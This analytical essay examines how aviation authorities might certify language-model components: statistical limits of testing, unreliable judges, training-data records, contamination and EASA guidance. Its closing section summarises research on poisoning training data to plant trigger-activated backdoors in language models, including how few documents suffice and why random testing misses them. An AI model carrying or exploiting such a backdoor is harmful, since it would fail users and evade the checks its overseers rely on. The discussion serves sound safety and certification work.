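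This reasoning suits a component that outputs a number, because a small difference in the calculation causes only a small difference in the result. It doesn't apply as easily to a language model, where a tiny difference in a score can change a word and then everything that follows. BF16, the format that failed in both helicopter examples, is also the usual one for language models. To put a language model through the same process, a developer would probably have to either reproduce the scores exactly, which is the most demanding of the four levels, or show that every text the model might produce after a near tie is equally safe. The second option is hard for free text but may be possible if the model can only choose from a short list of commands.

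### Repeatable and wrong

Repeatable output helps engineers trace failures, but it doesn't make the answers correct. As an extreme example, Qin and colleagues describe a useless program that meets their definition of determinism by giving every token a score of zero and always outputting the first token in its vocabulary.

A less extreme version is a model that gives the wrong answer at 499 feet every time. Running it again or comparing it with an identical copy would not reveal the mistake, because all the answers would agree. With sampling switched on, an uncertain model sometimes gives a different answer, which is a warning sign. Greedy decoding removes that sign because an answer with only a slight edge appears every time, whether it is right or wrong. *GYROval* cites a similar warning from Miller, a researcher who advises against testing models at temperature zero because it can distort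 estimates of their performance.

The guarantee also covers only identical prompts. "The aircraft is at 499 feet with its wheels up" and "Wheels up, altitude 499 feet" mean the same thing to a pilot, but they are different sequences of tokens, so even a repeatable model may produce different outputs for them. Yuan and colleagues list prompt formatting among the things that can change a model's results. Fixing the kernels, number format and hardware doesn't remove this variation, because it comes from the difference in input.

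The conventional altitude-warning program compares the altitude with 500, so testers can infer a lot about its behavior at all other heights from a few tests around that value. When a language model passes a test with one wording, they have no comparable reason to expect it to pass with another. Even if the model's output is fully repeatable, testers still have to decide how many different inputs to try and what a given number of passes would prove.

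## How much testing can prove about a system whose outputs vary

When a language model passes the test at 499 feet, the result shows only that it can give the right answer, because the next run may turn out differently. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, reran the same models on the same prompts with greedy decoding. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused the request changed. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall scores barely moved. The scores are therefore stable enough for ranking models, but they don't establish what a model will do at 499 feet on any given run.

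The tester can still measure how often the model fails. The test then produces an estimated failure probability, with a plausible upper bound on the true probability, instead of a pass.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability p on every run, and no run affects another. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n passes, the tester can rule out large values of p, since they would probably have produced a failure by then. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have given n straight passes less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

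p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A single pass therefore rules out almost nothing. One failure among 1,000 runs would raise the bound from about 0.3% to about 0.47%.

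The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. If an input fails once in 100 runs on average, the chance of missing the failure in n runs is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 299 runs. With three runs, the chance of seeing it is about 3%.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt. It found that a single run wrongly classifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and that three runs raise agreement to 95%. Running each prompt three times is a sensible way to make a benchmark score more stable, but it reveals little about rare failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures even at temperature zero, and warns that three or fewer runs do not guarantee failure-free behaviour.

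### Three billion hours

The 3/n rule works for hours as well as runs if the failure rate is constant. The next table applies it to the FAA's targets for whole systems, as if testing the software alone had to prove that a system meets them.

| Software level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |
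| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

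They also examined two popular ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as developers removed bugs. According to the fitted curve, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

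The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same input about three times in 10¹². But people make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were independent.

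Testers also can't easily check whether the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared failure occurs once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Testers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Failures may also not be independent when a system takes a majority vote among several language models, since their developers probably trained them on much of the same text.

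Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered redundancy and good engineering practice as well as testing and bug-fixing records. They argued that each kind of evidence supports a claim only up to some limit, and that even a combination would often fall short of the target by several orders of magnitude. Society could then do without the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less demanding target. They regarded lowering the target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not hide by overstating the evidence.

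How much reliability testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's original paper on ultra-high dependability for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In a retrospective about 20 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one.

Testing time also depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the 10⁻⁹ target in 16 days. They didn't think this helped with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It might help with a language model that a crew consults once an hour, because a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is then also 10⁻⁹ per answer. At one second per answer, three billion answers would take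 95 years on one machine, or five weeks on a thousand.

Testers may therefore have enough computing power but still lack three billion realistic questions and a reliable way to mark the answers. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 2011 that cheap computers make very long tests feasible, and that confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are trustworthy.

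### Why more runs cannot replace more inputs

A model can fail because of the input it receives or because of an unlucky run. To combine the two, let Pr(x) be the probability that input x occurs in service, and q(x) the probability that the model fails on it in any one run. The overall failure probability is

P = Σ Pr(x) × q(x)

with the sum taken over all possible inputs. For a fully repeatable model, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the formula becomes the one in Pai (2025), *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. Making a model repeatable removes the variation between runs, but P can stay exactly as high as before.

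A model might always fail in 1% of situations and never fail in the rest. A tester who can do 10,000 runs might pick 100 situations at random and run each 100 times. The chance that the model fails in none of those situations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the tester would see 10,000 passes, apply the 3/n rule, and conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, when it is actually 1%. If the tester had instead run 10,000 randomly chosen situations once each, about 100 runs would have failed.

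The general version comes from the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change if someone repeated the whole test. With m inputs and k runs of each,

variance = (variation between inputs) / m + (variation between runs) / (m × k)

Increasing k reduces only the second term. With a fixed number of runs, the best way to estimate the overall rate is usually to run as many different inputs as possible, once each.

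Repeated runs are useful when a particular input matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater runs the same prompts many times and raises the temperature setting to make rare failures more likely to appear. Models that scored similarly on a conventional test, which ran about 90 prompts three times each at temperature zero, sometimes had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. This is good evidence that a few runs can hide differences between models, but it covers only about 90 prompts.

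An average failure rate also may not show where the failures occur. A rate of one in a million could mean that every input has that small chance of failing, or that the warning never works in one rare condition, such as when the altimeter reading is marked invalid. The low average doesn't help a crew in that condition. For a safety function, an assessor would probably want a separate failure limit for each dangerous condition, and enough different inputs within each condition to test whether the system meets the limit.

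### What the bound assumes

The 3/n rule applies only when trials are independent. Broadwater treats each run as independent but calls this an approximation, because runs may share temporary server conditions. If they do, the calculated uncertainty may be too small.

Pai's example of a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign shows how much can depend on assuming that errors are independent. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. Pai allows the model to miss the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance that the system fails to confirm the sign, because the model misses it in seven or more images, is about 0.00005, below the limit of 0.0002. If the misses share a cause that spoils all 12 images together, such as dirt on the lens, that chance could be close to 10%.

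Even measuring the per-image miss rate takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that testers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate an error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1% chance of being further out. Thousands of frames from one video would not be enough, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and so are not independent.

The tests also have to resemble actual use. Covering all the conditions systematically quickly becomes impossible, because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Airbus and Spanish research institutes, makes this point about a network that takes 26 inputs, mainly loads on part of an aircraft, and estimates how close that part is to six kinds of structural failure. Trying just a high and a low value of each input would take 2²⁶ tests, or about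 67 million.

Random sampling avoids this explosion, since the 3/n bound is the same whether the system has two inputs or two million. But testers must sample inputs at the frequencies that will occur in service. Engineers may know those frequencies fairly well for loads on a wing, but hardly anyone knows in advance how pilots will word their questions to a new assistant. If a type of question makes up 0.1% of the tests and 5% of actual use, the test gives it a fiftieth of the weight it should have. Another problem is that test questions the model saw in training can make it look better than it is.

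Finally, the model has to stay the same. Once developers retrain it or change its settings, the earlier passes came from a different system, so the count starts again unless they can show that the change doesn't matter. OpenAI attaches a system fingerprint to responses to help customers track such changes in its hosted models, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). A tester could use the fingerprint to notice that some of the evidence is out of date, but not to get the old model back.

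### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

All these calculations also assume that someone can recognise a failure. This is straightforward for Lacasa and colleagues' network, because simulations or experiments give a true value for each test input. It would also be straightforward for a language model that could answer only "warn" or "don't warn". But when the model writes a paragraph of advice, someone has to decide whether an omission or an ambiguous phrase counts as a failure.

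People can't read millions of answers, so testers often use another language model to judge them. The results can depend heavily on the marking method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Different marking procedures gave sharply different rates of unsafe answers for the same text. The paper treats this as an informal observation because its author's criteria were subjective, but somebody has to choose the criteria for any marking procedure.

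A consistent judge does not guarantee a repeatable result either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same evaluation twice, comparing four versions of a model on 200 prompts with one greedy answer to each. In the first evaluation, a version trained with a method called GRPO gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline. In the second, it gave them 5.5 points less often. When the judge marked the saved answers from the second evaluation five more times, the GRPO version still came out 4.5 points better. The judge was fairly consistent on those answers, but marking them again could not reveal that newly generated answers would reverse the ranking. The marking program also counted an answer as safe whenever the call to the judge failed, and it did not record how often that happened. A certification test would need to treat such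 answers as unmarked.

If the judge overlooks 20% of failures at random, a run of n passes supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.75/n instead of 3/n, and the tester can make up the difference with 25% more runs. More runs don't help if the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a correct instruction with the wrong unit, because the model could fail that way any number of times without the test recording it.

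A judge can also reject good answers. If it rejects one good answer in 1,000, a test of three billion answers would produce three million false alarms. Someone would have to check every rejected answer, because a single real failure among them would change the result.

### Testing with the randomness switched off

Repeatable output makes testing much simpler, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it can give a false sense of safety. Greedy decoding reveals only one of the answers that a model might give. If that answer is safe, the test records no risk for the prompt, even though the model might give a harmful answer in 1% of runs with sampling switched on. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k runs is

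1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this comes to about 15%. Users can easily reach 16 runs by pressing a "regenerate" button, and some systems generate many candidate answers automatically. Joshi and colleagues also report that the gap between the greedy result and this repeated-sampling risk was wider for more capable models. They mostly tested older open-weight models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

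The argument is right about systems that sample in service, since a greedy test examines a different system from the one people will use. It is weaker against deterministic systems, because a model that also runs greedily in service, with repeatable arithmetic, will not give the 1% answer to that exact prompt. Part of the reported gap also comes from comparing 16 runs with one, since any q above zero produces a larger risk over 16 runs.

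Certification testers should use the same decoding settings as the finished product. They may still want to sample during development even if the product won't, because when a harmful answer has a substantial probability, a slightly different prompt could make it the most likely answer. If the product does use sampling, Joshi and colleagues suggest aiming for *distributional reproducibility*, meaning that the frequency of each kind of answer stays stable even though individual answers vary. This goal is useful because a measured failure rate means little if those frequencies shift.

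### Random failures and design faults

The FAA accepts parts that sometimes break, so a developer might reasonably ask why the agency should treat a model with a measured error rate differently from a valve with a measured failure rate.

The usual reply is that a model's errors are design faults shared by every copy, like bugs in conventional software. For such faults, aviation relies on a rigorous development process instead of a failure rate.

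Sampling blurs the distinction a little. Two copies of a model with different random seeds can give different answers, so a wrong answer caused by the seed does resemble a random hardware failure. A majority vote over many runs will nearly always be right if the model has a 30% chance of being wrong at 499 feet, but nearly always wrong if the chance is 60%. Training determines that chance, which is the same for every copy.

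The model in the taxiing example is fixed and gives the same response to the same image, so its errors are systematic. But the images arrive in an unpredictable order, so in service the errors also occur with some long-run frequency. As a compromise, Pai therefore includes the model's errors in the same fault calculation as the hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. He expects authorities to require a numerical target for learned components in addition to a development assurance level. The example is also undemanding, because the pilot is still the main safeguard, the failure is classed as minor, and the target for the whole function is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

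Engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to estimate the probability of design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who consider such estimates pointless and fear that people will fool themselves with the results. Others have used the impossibility of proving a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ to defend the older version of DO-178, which didn't ask for such a proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both groups are claiming that some practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

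Conventional Level A software has not passed three billion hours of testing either, so it would be unfair to reject a language model for that reason alone. But conventional software is also supported by other evidence, such as traceability and structural coverage. Much of that evidence is missing for a language model, so the case for certifying it has to rely more on test results.

### A proposal for a statistical certificate

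Levy and Perl propose to make test results the core of the approval. In the first stage, an authority sets two quantities: δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. For a car's camera, ε might cover glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. In the second stage, a tester uses a method called RoMA to find out whether the system meets the limit:

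1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and create many slightly altered copies within ε.
2. For each copy, record the highest score that the model gives to any wrong class.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, apply a mathematical transformation that may make them fit.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would score highly enough to cause an error.

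An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The system is certified only if the average plus the margin is at most δ. The tester needs the model's scores but not its weights, and can repeat the procedure after every update.

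The proposal usefully separates the public decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it, and another tester can check the result. In one comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

It is much less convincing for Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system, for which they choose a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An error of about one percentage point would be ten million times that target. The fitted curve would have to be accurate about six standard deviations from its centre, where an ordinary sample contains no data.

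The safety margin creates a further difficulty. For n inputs and an accepted error chance α, Hoeffding's margin is

√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹, a tester using Hoeffding's bound would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if the estimated failure rate were zero. A tester who simply counted passes and failures would need about 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real one to future work.

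The certificate also covers less than a reader might expect. gRoMA starts from pictures that the model already classifies correctly, so it measures how easily a disturbance causes an error and doesn't count the pedestrians that the model misses in undisturbed pictures. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling may overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and they exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside ε.

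Language models fit the method poorly. When testers changed single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates could still be accurate. In an exhaustive check, RoMA put the share of correct results at 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε, or replacing words with similar ones instead of changing letters, until the scores fit. These changes may restore the guarantee, but it may not cover the typing errors that pilots will still make.

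Suppose that an authority accepts such a certificate but thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its assumptions is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, works through a similar case for aircraft. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% turn out to have 10⁻², a passenger on a new model faces a risk of

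0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong, so making the claimed 10⁻⁷ smaller would hardly change the total. A separate argument that limits the damage would help far more. If the passenger could be sure that even the bad models were no worse than 10⁻⁴, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. For an aircraft with a language model on board, that argument might rest on a conventional altitude warning that works whatever the model outputs. Strigini adds that a period of closely monitored operation without surprises also reduces the risk people should expect. However, a developer who replaces the model would have to collect much of that experience again.

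## What certifiers need to know about training data and what records exist

Tests can't supply all the evidence needed to certify a machine-learning component, and EASA wants some of the rest to come from the training data. An applicant who can show what data a model learned from has a reason to expect it to work in cases nobody tested. Applicants can't show this for most generative models, because the developer keeps the records secret, the records no longer exist, or nobody made them.

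### What the data have to show

EASA's 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) tells applicants to write requirements for their data, much as they would for code, and to check the data against them throughout preparation. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, names it as the basis for the agency's rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data, and a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the different branches of aviation. In September 2026, EASA advised other authorities to ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data sets. It also suggested asking about data sources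 before discussing a detailed approval route.

For example, suppose the operational design domain of the camera-based landing aid includes five levels of visibility, four kinds of light, three kinds of runway, five kinds of weather and ten distances from touchdown. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 3,000 combinations. One method EASA describes is to divide the domain into cells like these and count the data points in each. If the cell for a short runway in snow at night is empty, the developers know they still need pictures taken in those conditions.

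When checking whether training data is *complete*, as with systematic testing, every added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover, and nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. EASA expects applicants to need several methods and a lot of expert judgement, case by case.

Data is *representative* if conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service. This matters for the same reason as it does with test questions. Developers can use standard statistical tests to compare simple quantities, such as altitude or brightness, with their expected distribution, but whole images need more elaborate methods.

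The data can also be wrong. The camera that took the training pictures may differ from the one on the aircraft, someone cleaning the data may delete unusual but real cases, and annotators may mark the runway in the wrong place. EASA singles out labels because they serve as the truth during training.

For safety-related applications, EASA also wants the set of test pictures to share no data points with the sets that developers used to train and tune the model. For low-criticality applications, it might accept a certain proportion of shared data.

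The applicant should be able to trace each data set back to its source through every intermediate version and show that each operation along the way is reproducible. Then, if someone discovers three years later that all the pictures from one airport have bad labels, the developers can find those pictures and the models trained on them. To do this, they have to keep data under configuration control, as they do with code, so that "the training set for version 2" always means the same files.

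EASA lets an applicant that uses open data, or buys data under contract, treat a later stage of the process as the data's origin if it explains how the source managed the data up to that point. A company could probably do this for weather records bought from a national weather service, but to use another developer's language model, it would have to explain how that developer managed trillions of words of training data.

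Even small projects have gaps in their records. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial certification of a system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from the air. The team placed the system at Level D. Some of the image records did not give the lighting or weather, so nobody could fully check whether the data set covered those conditions, and it lost marks. The team kept major changes to the data and model under version control but had no structured process for updates after certification.

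The method takes a weighted average of the marks for all activities, and a total of 80 out of 100 counts as "strong assurance". Good results elsewhere can therefore make up for a gap in the data records. That may be acceptable at Level D, where a failure has minor effects. At a higher level, an assessor would probably want a minimum mark for the data alone.

### Records never made, lost or withheld

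The developers of a landing aid choose its training pictures themselves, but most of a language model's training text comes from the web and is chosen by programs. Crawlers copy the pages, and other programs extract the text, remove duplicates and spam, score the rest for quality and keep the highest-scoring text. In the open research project DataComp-LM (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues started with about 240 trillion tokens of web text and kept about 4 trillion for their main training set, which is still more than anyone could read.

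At this scale, developers check their training-data filters by looking at samples and at the scores of the resulting models. They may save the filtering rules without logging what the rules did to each page. Nobody records whether a page about landing in a crosswind concerns an airliner or a flight simulator, or whether its advice is correct. A developer that kept the original text and the filtering code could rerun the filters to reconstruct part of the missing record, but it would still need a way to judge the content.

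Other records once existed but have disappeared or been deleted. Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer available ten years later, so a list of addresses is a poor substitute for the stored text. Court filings made public in 2024 revealed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3, and that the employees who compiled them had left the company. If an applicant needs a record that has been lost, the only remedy is to train a new model on documented data.

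Training data can also include text written by other models. If model B learned partly from model A's answers, a full account of B's training data also has to cover A's. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their main models and found that only seven said which other models theirs depended on.

Companies also withhold records they have. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Developers may also regard their choice of data as a trade secret, or have licensed text under contracts that forbid them from disclosing details.

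Companies can still be open about their training data despite these pressures. IBM received full marks for describing how it acquired its data and what the data contained, while Midjourney and Mistral received none. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences this large reflect the companies' own choices. IBM may be an unusually favourable case, since it sells mainly to businesses and the model assessed, Granite 3.3, comes from a family of fairly small models. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

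For certification, withheld records are the easiest of these gaps to close, because an authority can inspect the data without the public seeing it. Aircraft suppliers already show regulators confidential designs, and a model developer could let an assessor inspect its data on similar terms. Confidential access would not help if the developer deleted a record or never made it.

### Coverage nobody can demonstrate

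Suppose a company wants to offer pilots a language model that answers questions about emergency procedures. Its operational design domain would have to cover the aircraft type, the phase of flight, the kind of failure and the many ways a tired pilot might phrase a question. If pilots speak to the model, the domain would also have to cover their accents, an example EASA gives. The model was almost certainly trained on some aviation text, which may include manuals, accident reports, examination questions and arguments on enthusiasts' forums. Without training-data records, the company can't say how much of that text concerns this aircraft or how much is out of date.

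*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026), which proposes combining language models with a structured database of aviation knowledge, describes two problems with these models. A model's training data doesn't include safety orders that regulators issued after the data was collected. The model also gives no source for its recommendations, so a safety engineer can't check where they came from. The paper calls this a fundamental violation of the traceability that standards such as DO-178C require.

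That wording conflates two kinds of link. DO-178C requires links between requirements, code and tests. The other kind links an answer to a page in a manual, and a developer can provide it by having the system look up the manual and cite the page. The pilot can then check the answer, and the system can use the latest edition of the manual. But the citation doesn't show what the model learned before it was connected to the manual, or how that might lead it to misread the page.

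Complete records would help only partly. An assessor could search the training text for the aircraft's name and count the results, but to fill in a table like the one for the landing aid, someone would first have to decide what the cells are. Brightness and distance have natural scales, but there is no agreed scale for the ways of asking about an engine fire. EASA expects operating conditions to be harder to define for systems that learn from unlabelled data, because there are no labels to suggest which conditions matter.

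Another possibility is to use statistical theory to limit how much worse a model can do in service than in training. EASA's concept paper gives one such limit:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated a pattern that type of model can fit. The limit gets tighter with more data and looser with a more complex model. If d is one million, n is ten million and δ is 5%, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, which makes the limit useless for a safety case. With ten billion examples, the limit falls to about 3 points.

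EASA acknowledges that for large neural networks these limits are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the conditions in service. A cockpit assistant trained on a web crawl would not meet that assumption. The concept paper mentions other limits that do not depend on the model's complexity. Applicants calculate these from test results, which requires a large test set separate from the training data.

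### Test questions the model may have seen

Nobody can confirm that a test set is separate from the training data without knowing what the training data contained. Researchers call it *contamination* when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model saw 300 of them, with the answers, during training. If it gets all of those right and 80% of the rest, it scores 86%, and the applicant underestimates its error rate on new questions by six points. If it gets all 1,000 right, only 700 of those answers are evidence about new cases, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.43% instead of 0.3%. The applicant can't make this correction because nobody knows how many questions the model saw or which ones.

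EASA's concession for low-criticality systems has the same problem, because an applicant without the training data can't calculate the ratio of shared data. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, including IBM, adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows how much training data can overlap with test problems. The researchers searched the training text of Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, published the data. They found exact copies of half the problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and *semantic duplicates* (the same problem in different words) for 78% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Filters that match strings of words usually miss semantic duplicates. Adding such duplicates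 to a model's training raised its test scores.

A rule that test and training data must share no data points would therefore not prevent most of this contamination. A pilot's exam question with the numbers changed is a different data point, but a model that has seen the original has an advantage.

Practising on similar problems can be a legitimate way to learn, and pilots also study old examination papers. In the same research, training on duplicates of some problems also improved the model's scores on other problems from the same test that it had not seen, so it had learned more than a list of answers. A certifier needs to know whether the test still predicts performance in service. A model that has practised on the test problems may do equally well in service if real questions closely resemble them, but emergencies tend to be unlike any of the test problems.

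### Tampering nobody can rule out

The data may also contain text that someone planted to corrupt the model, which is called *poisoning*. Some poisoned text gives the model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can write some of the training text, because developers collect it from the public internet.

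*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. These documents were meant to create a harmless, easily measured backdoor: the model should produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

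The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, about 600 times as much.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. When the trigger was absent, the models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well as before on standard tests.

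This is strong evidence against the idea that a large data set dilutes the problem away, but the largest model tested was small by current standards, and a behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish might need more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later stages of commercial training, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

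Ordinary testing is a poor defence against backdoors, because a random sample of inputs will almost never contain a trigger that an attacker chose for its rarity. Passing ten thousand such tests is therefore almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. A model with a backdoor could have a tiny average failure rate, because it would fail only when the attacker wanted it to.

Conventional file protection doesn't solve this either. EASA's data requirements include mechanisms to prevent corruption while data are stored, processed or sent across a network. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that the file hasn't changed since it arrived, but not whether the web page it came from had already been poisoned. EASA's concept paper covers deliberate poisoning under separate objectives for information security.

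The result has prompted calls for better records. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a University of Southampton policy article, compares data sets to leaking pipes and argues that nobody can filter poisoned data out later. The experiment with clean training suggests this is too pessimistic, at least for some backdoors. Records have a more modest value because, as Souly and colleagues note, the attacker has to act first, so a defender with the data can examine it afterwards. The search would still be hard. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest data set in the study would hold about 155 million documents, and only one in 620,000 would be poisoned. But with a stored copy, someone who learned of a suspicious website could at least find its pages and retrain without them.

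### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about training data, though neither was designed for certification. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used. Under the Act, this summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" (quoted by the policy organisation Open Future, 2024). The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, while allowing for trade secrets. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a policy brief written before the official form for the summary existed, describes the requirement as an implicit trade-off between competing interests.

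The European Commission published the official template in July 2025. Providers use it to describe the kinds of data they used, name the large public data sets, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10% of domains by volume. They give the total amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

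California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data sets. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number and types of data points, how the developer cleaned the data and when it collected them. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace. A general-purpose model that someone later builds into a cockpit product would not qualify, so its developer would still have to publish the summary. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

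The transparency index is voluntary and more demanding. Wan and colleagues scored each company's main model, as of May 2025, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from stricter scoring, because the team replaced more than half the indicators and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

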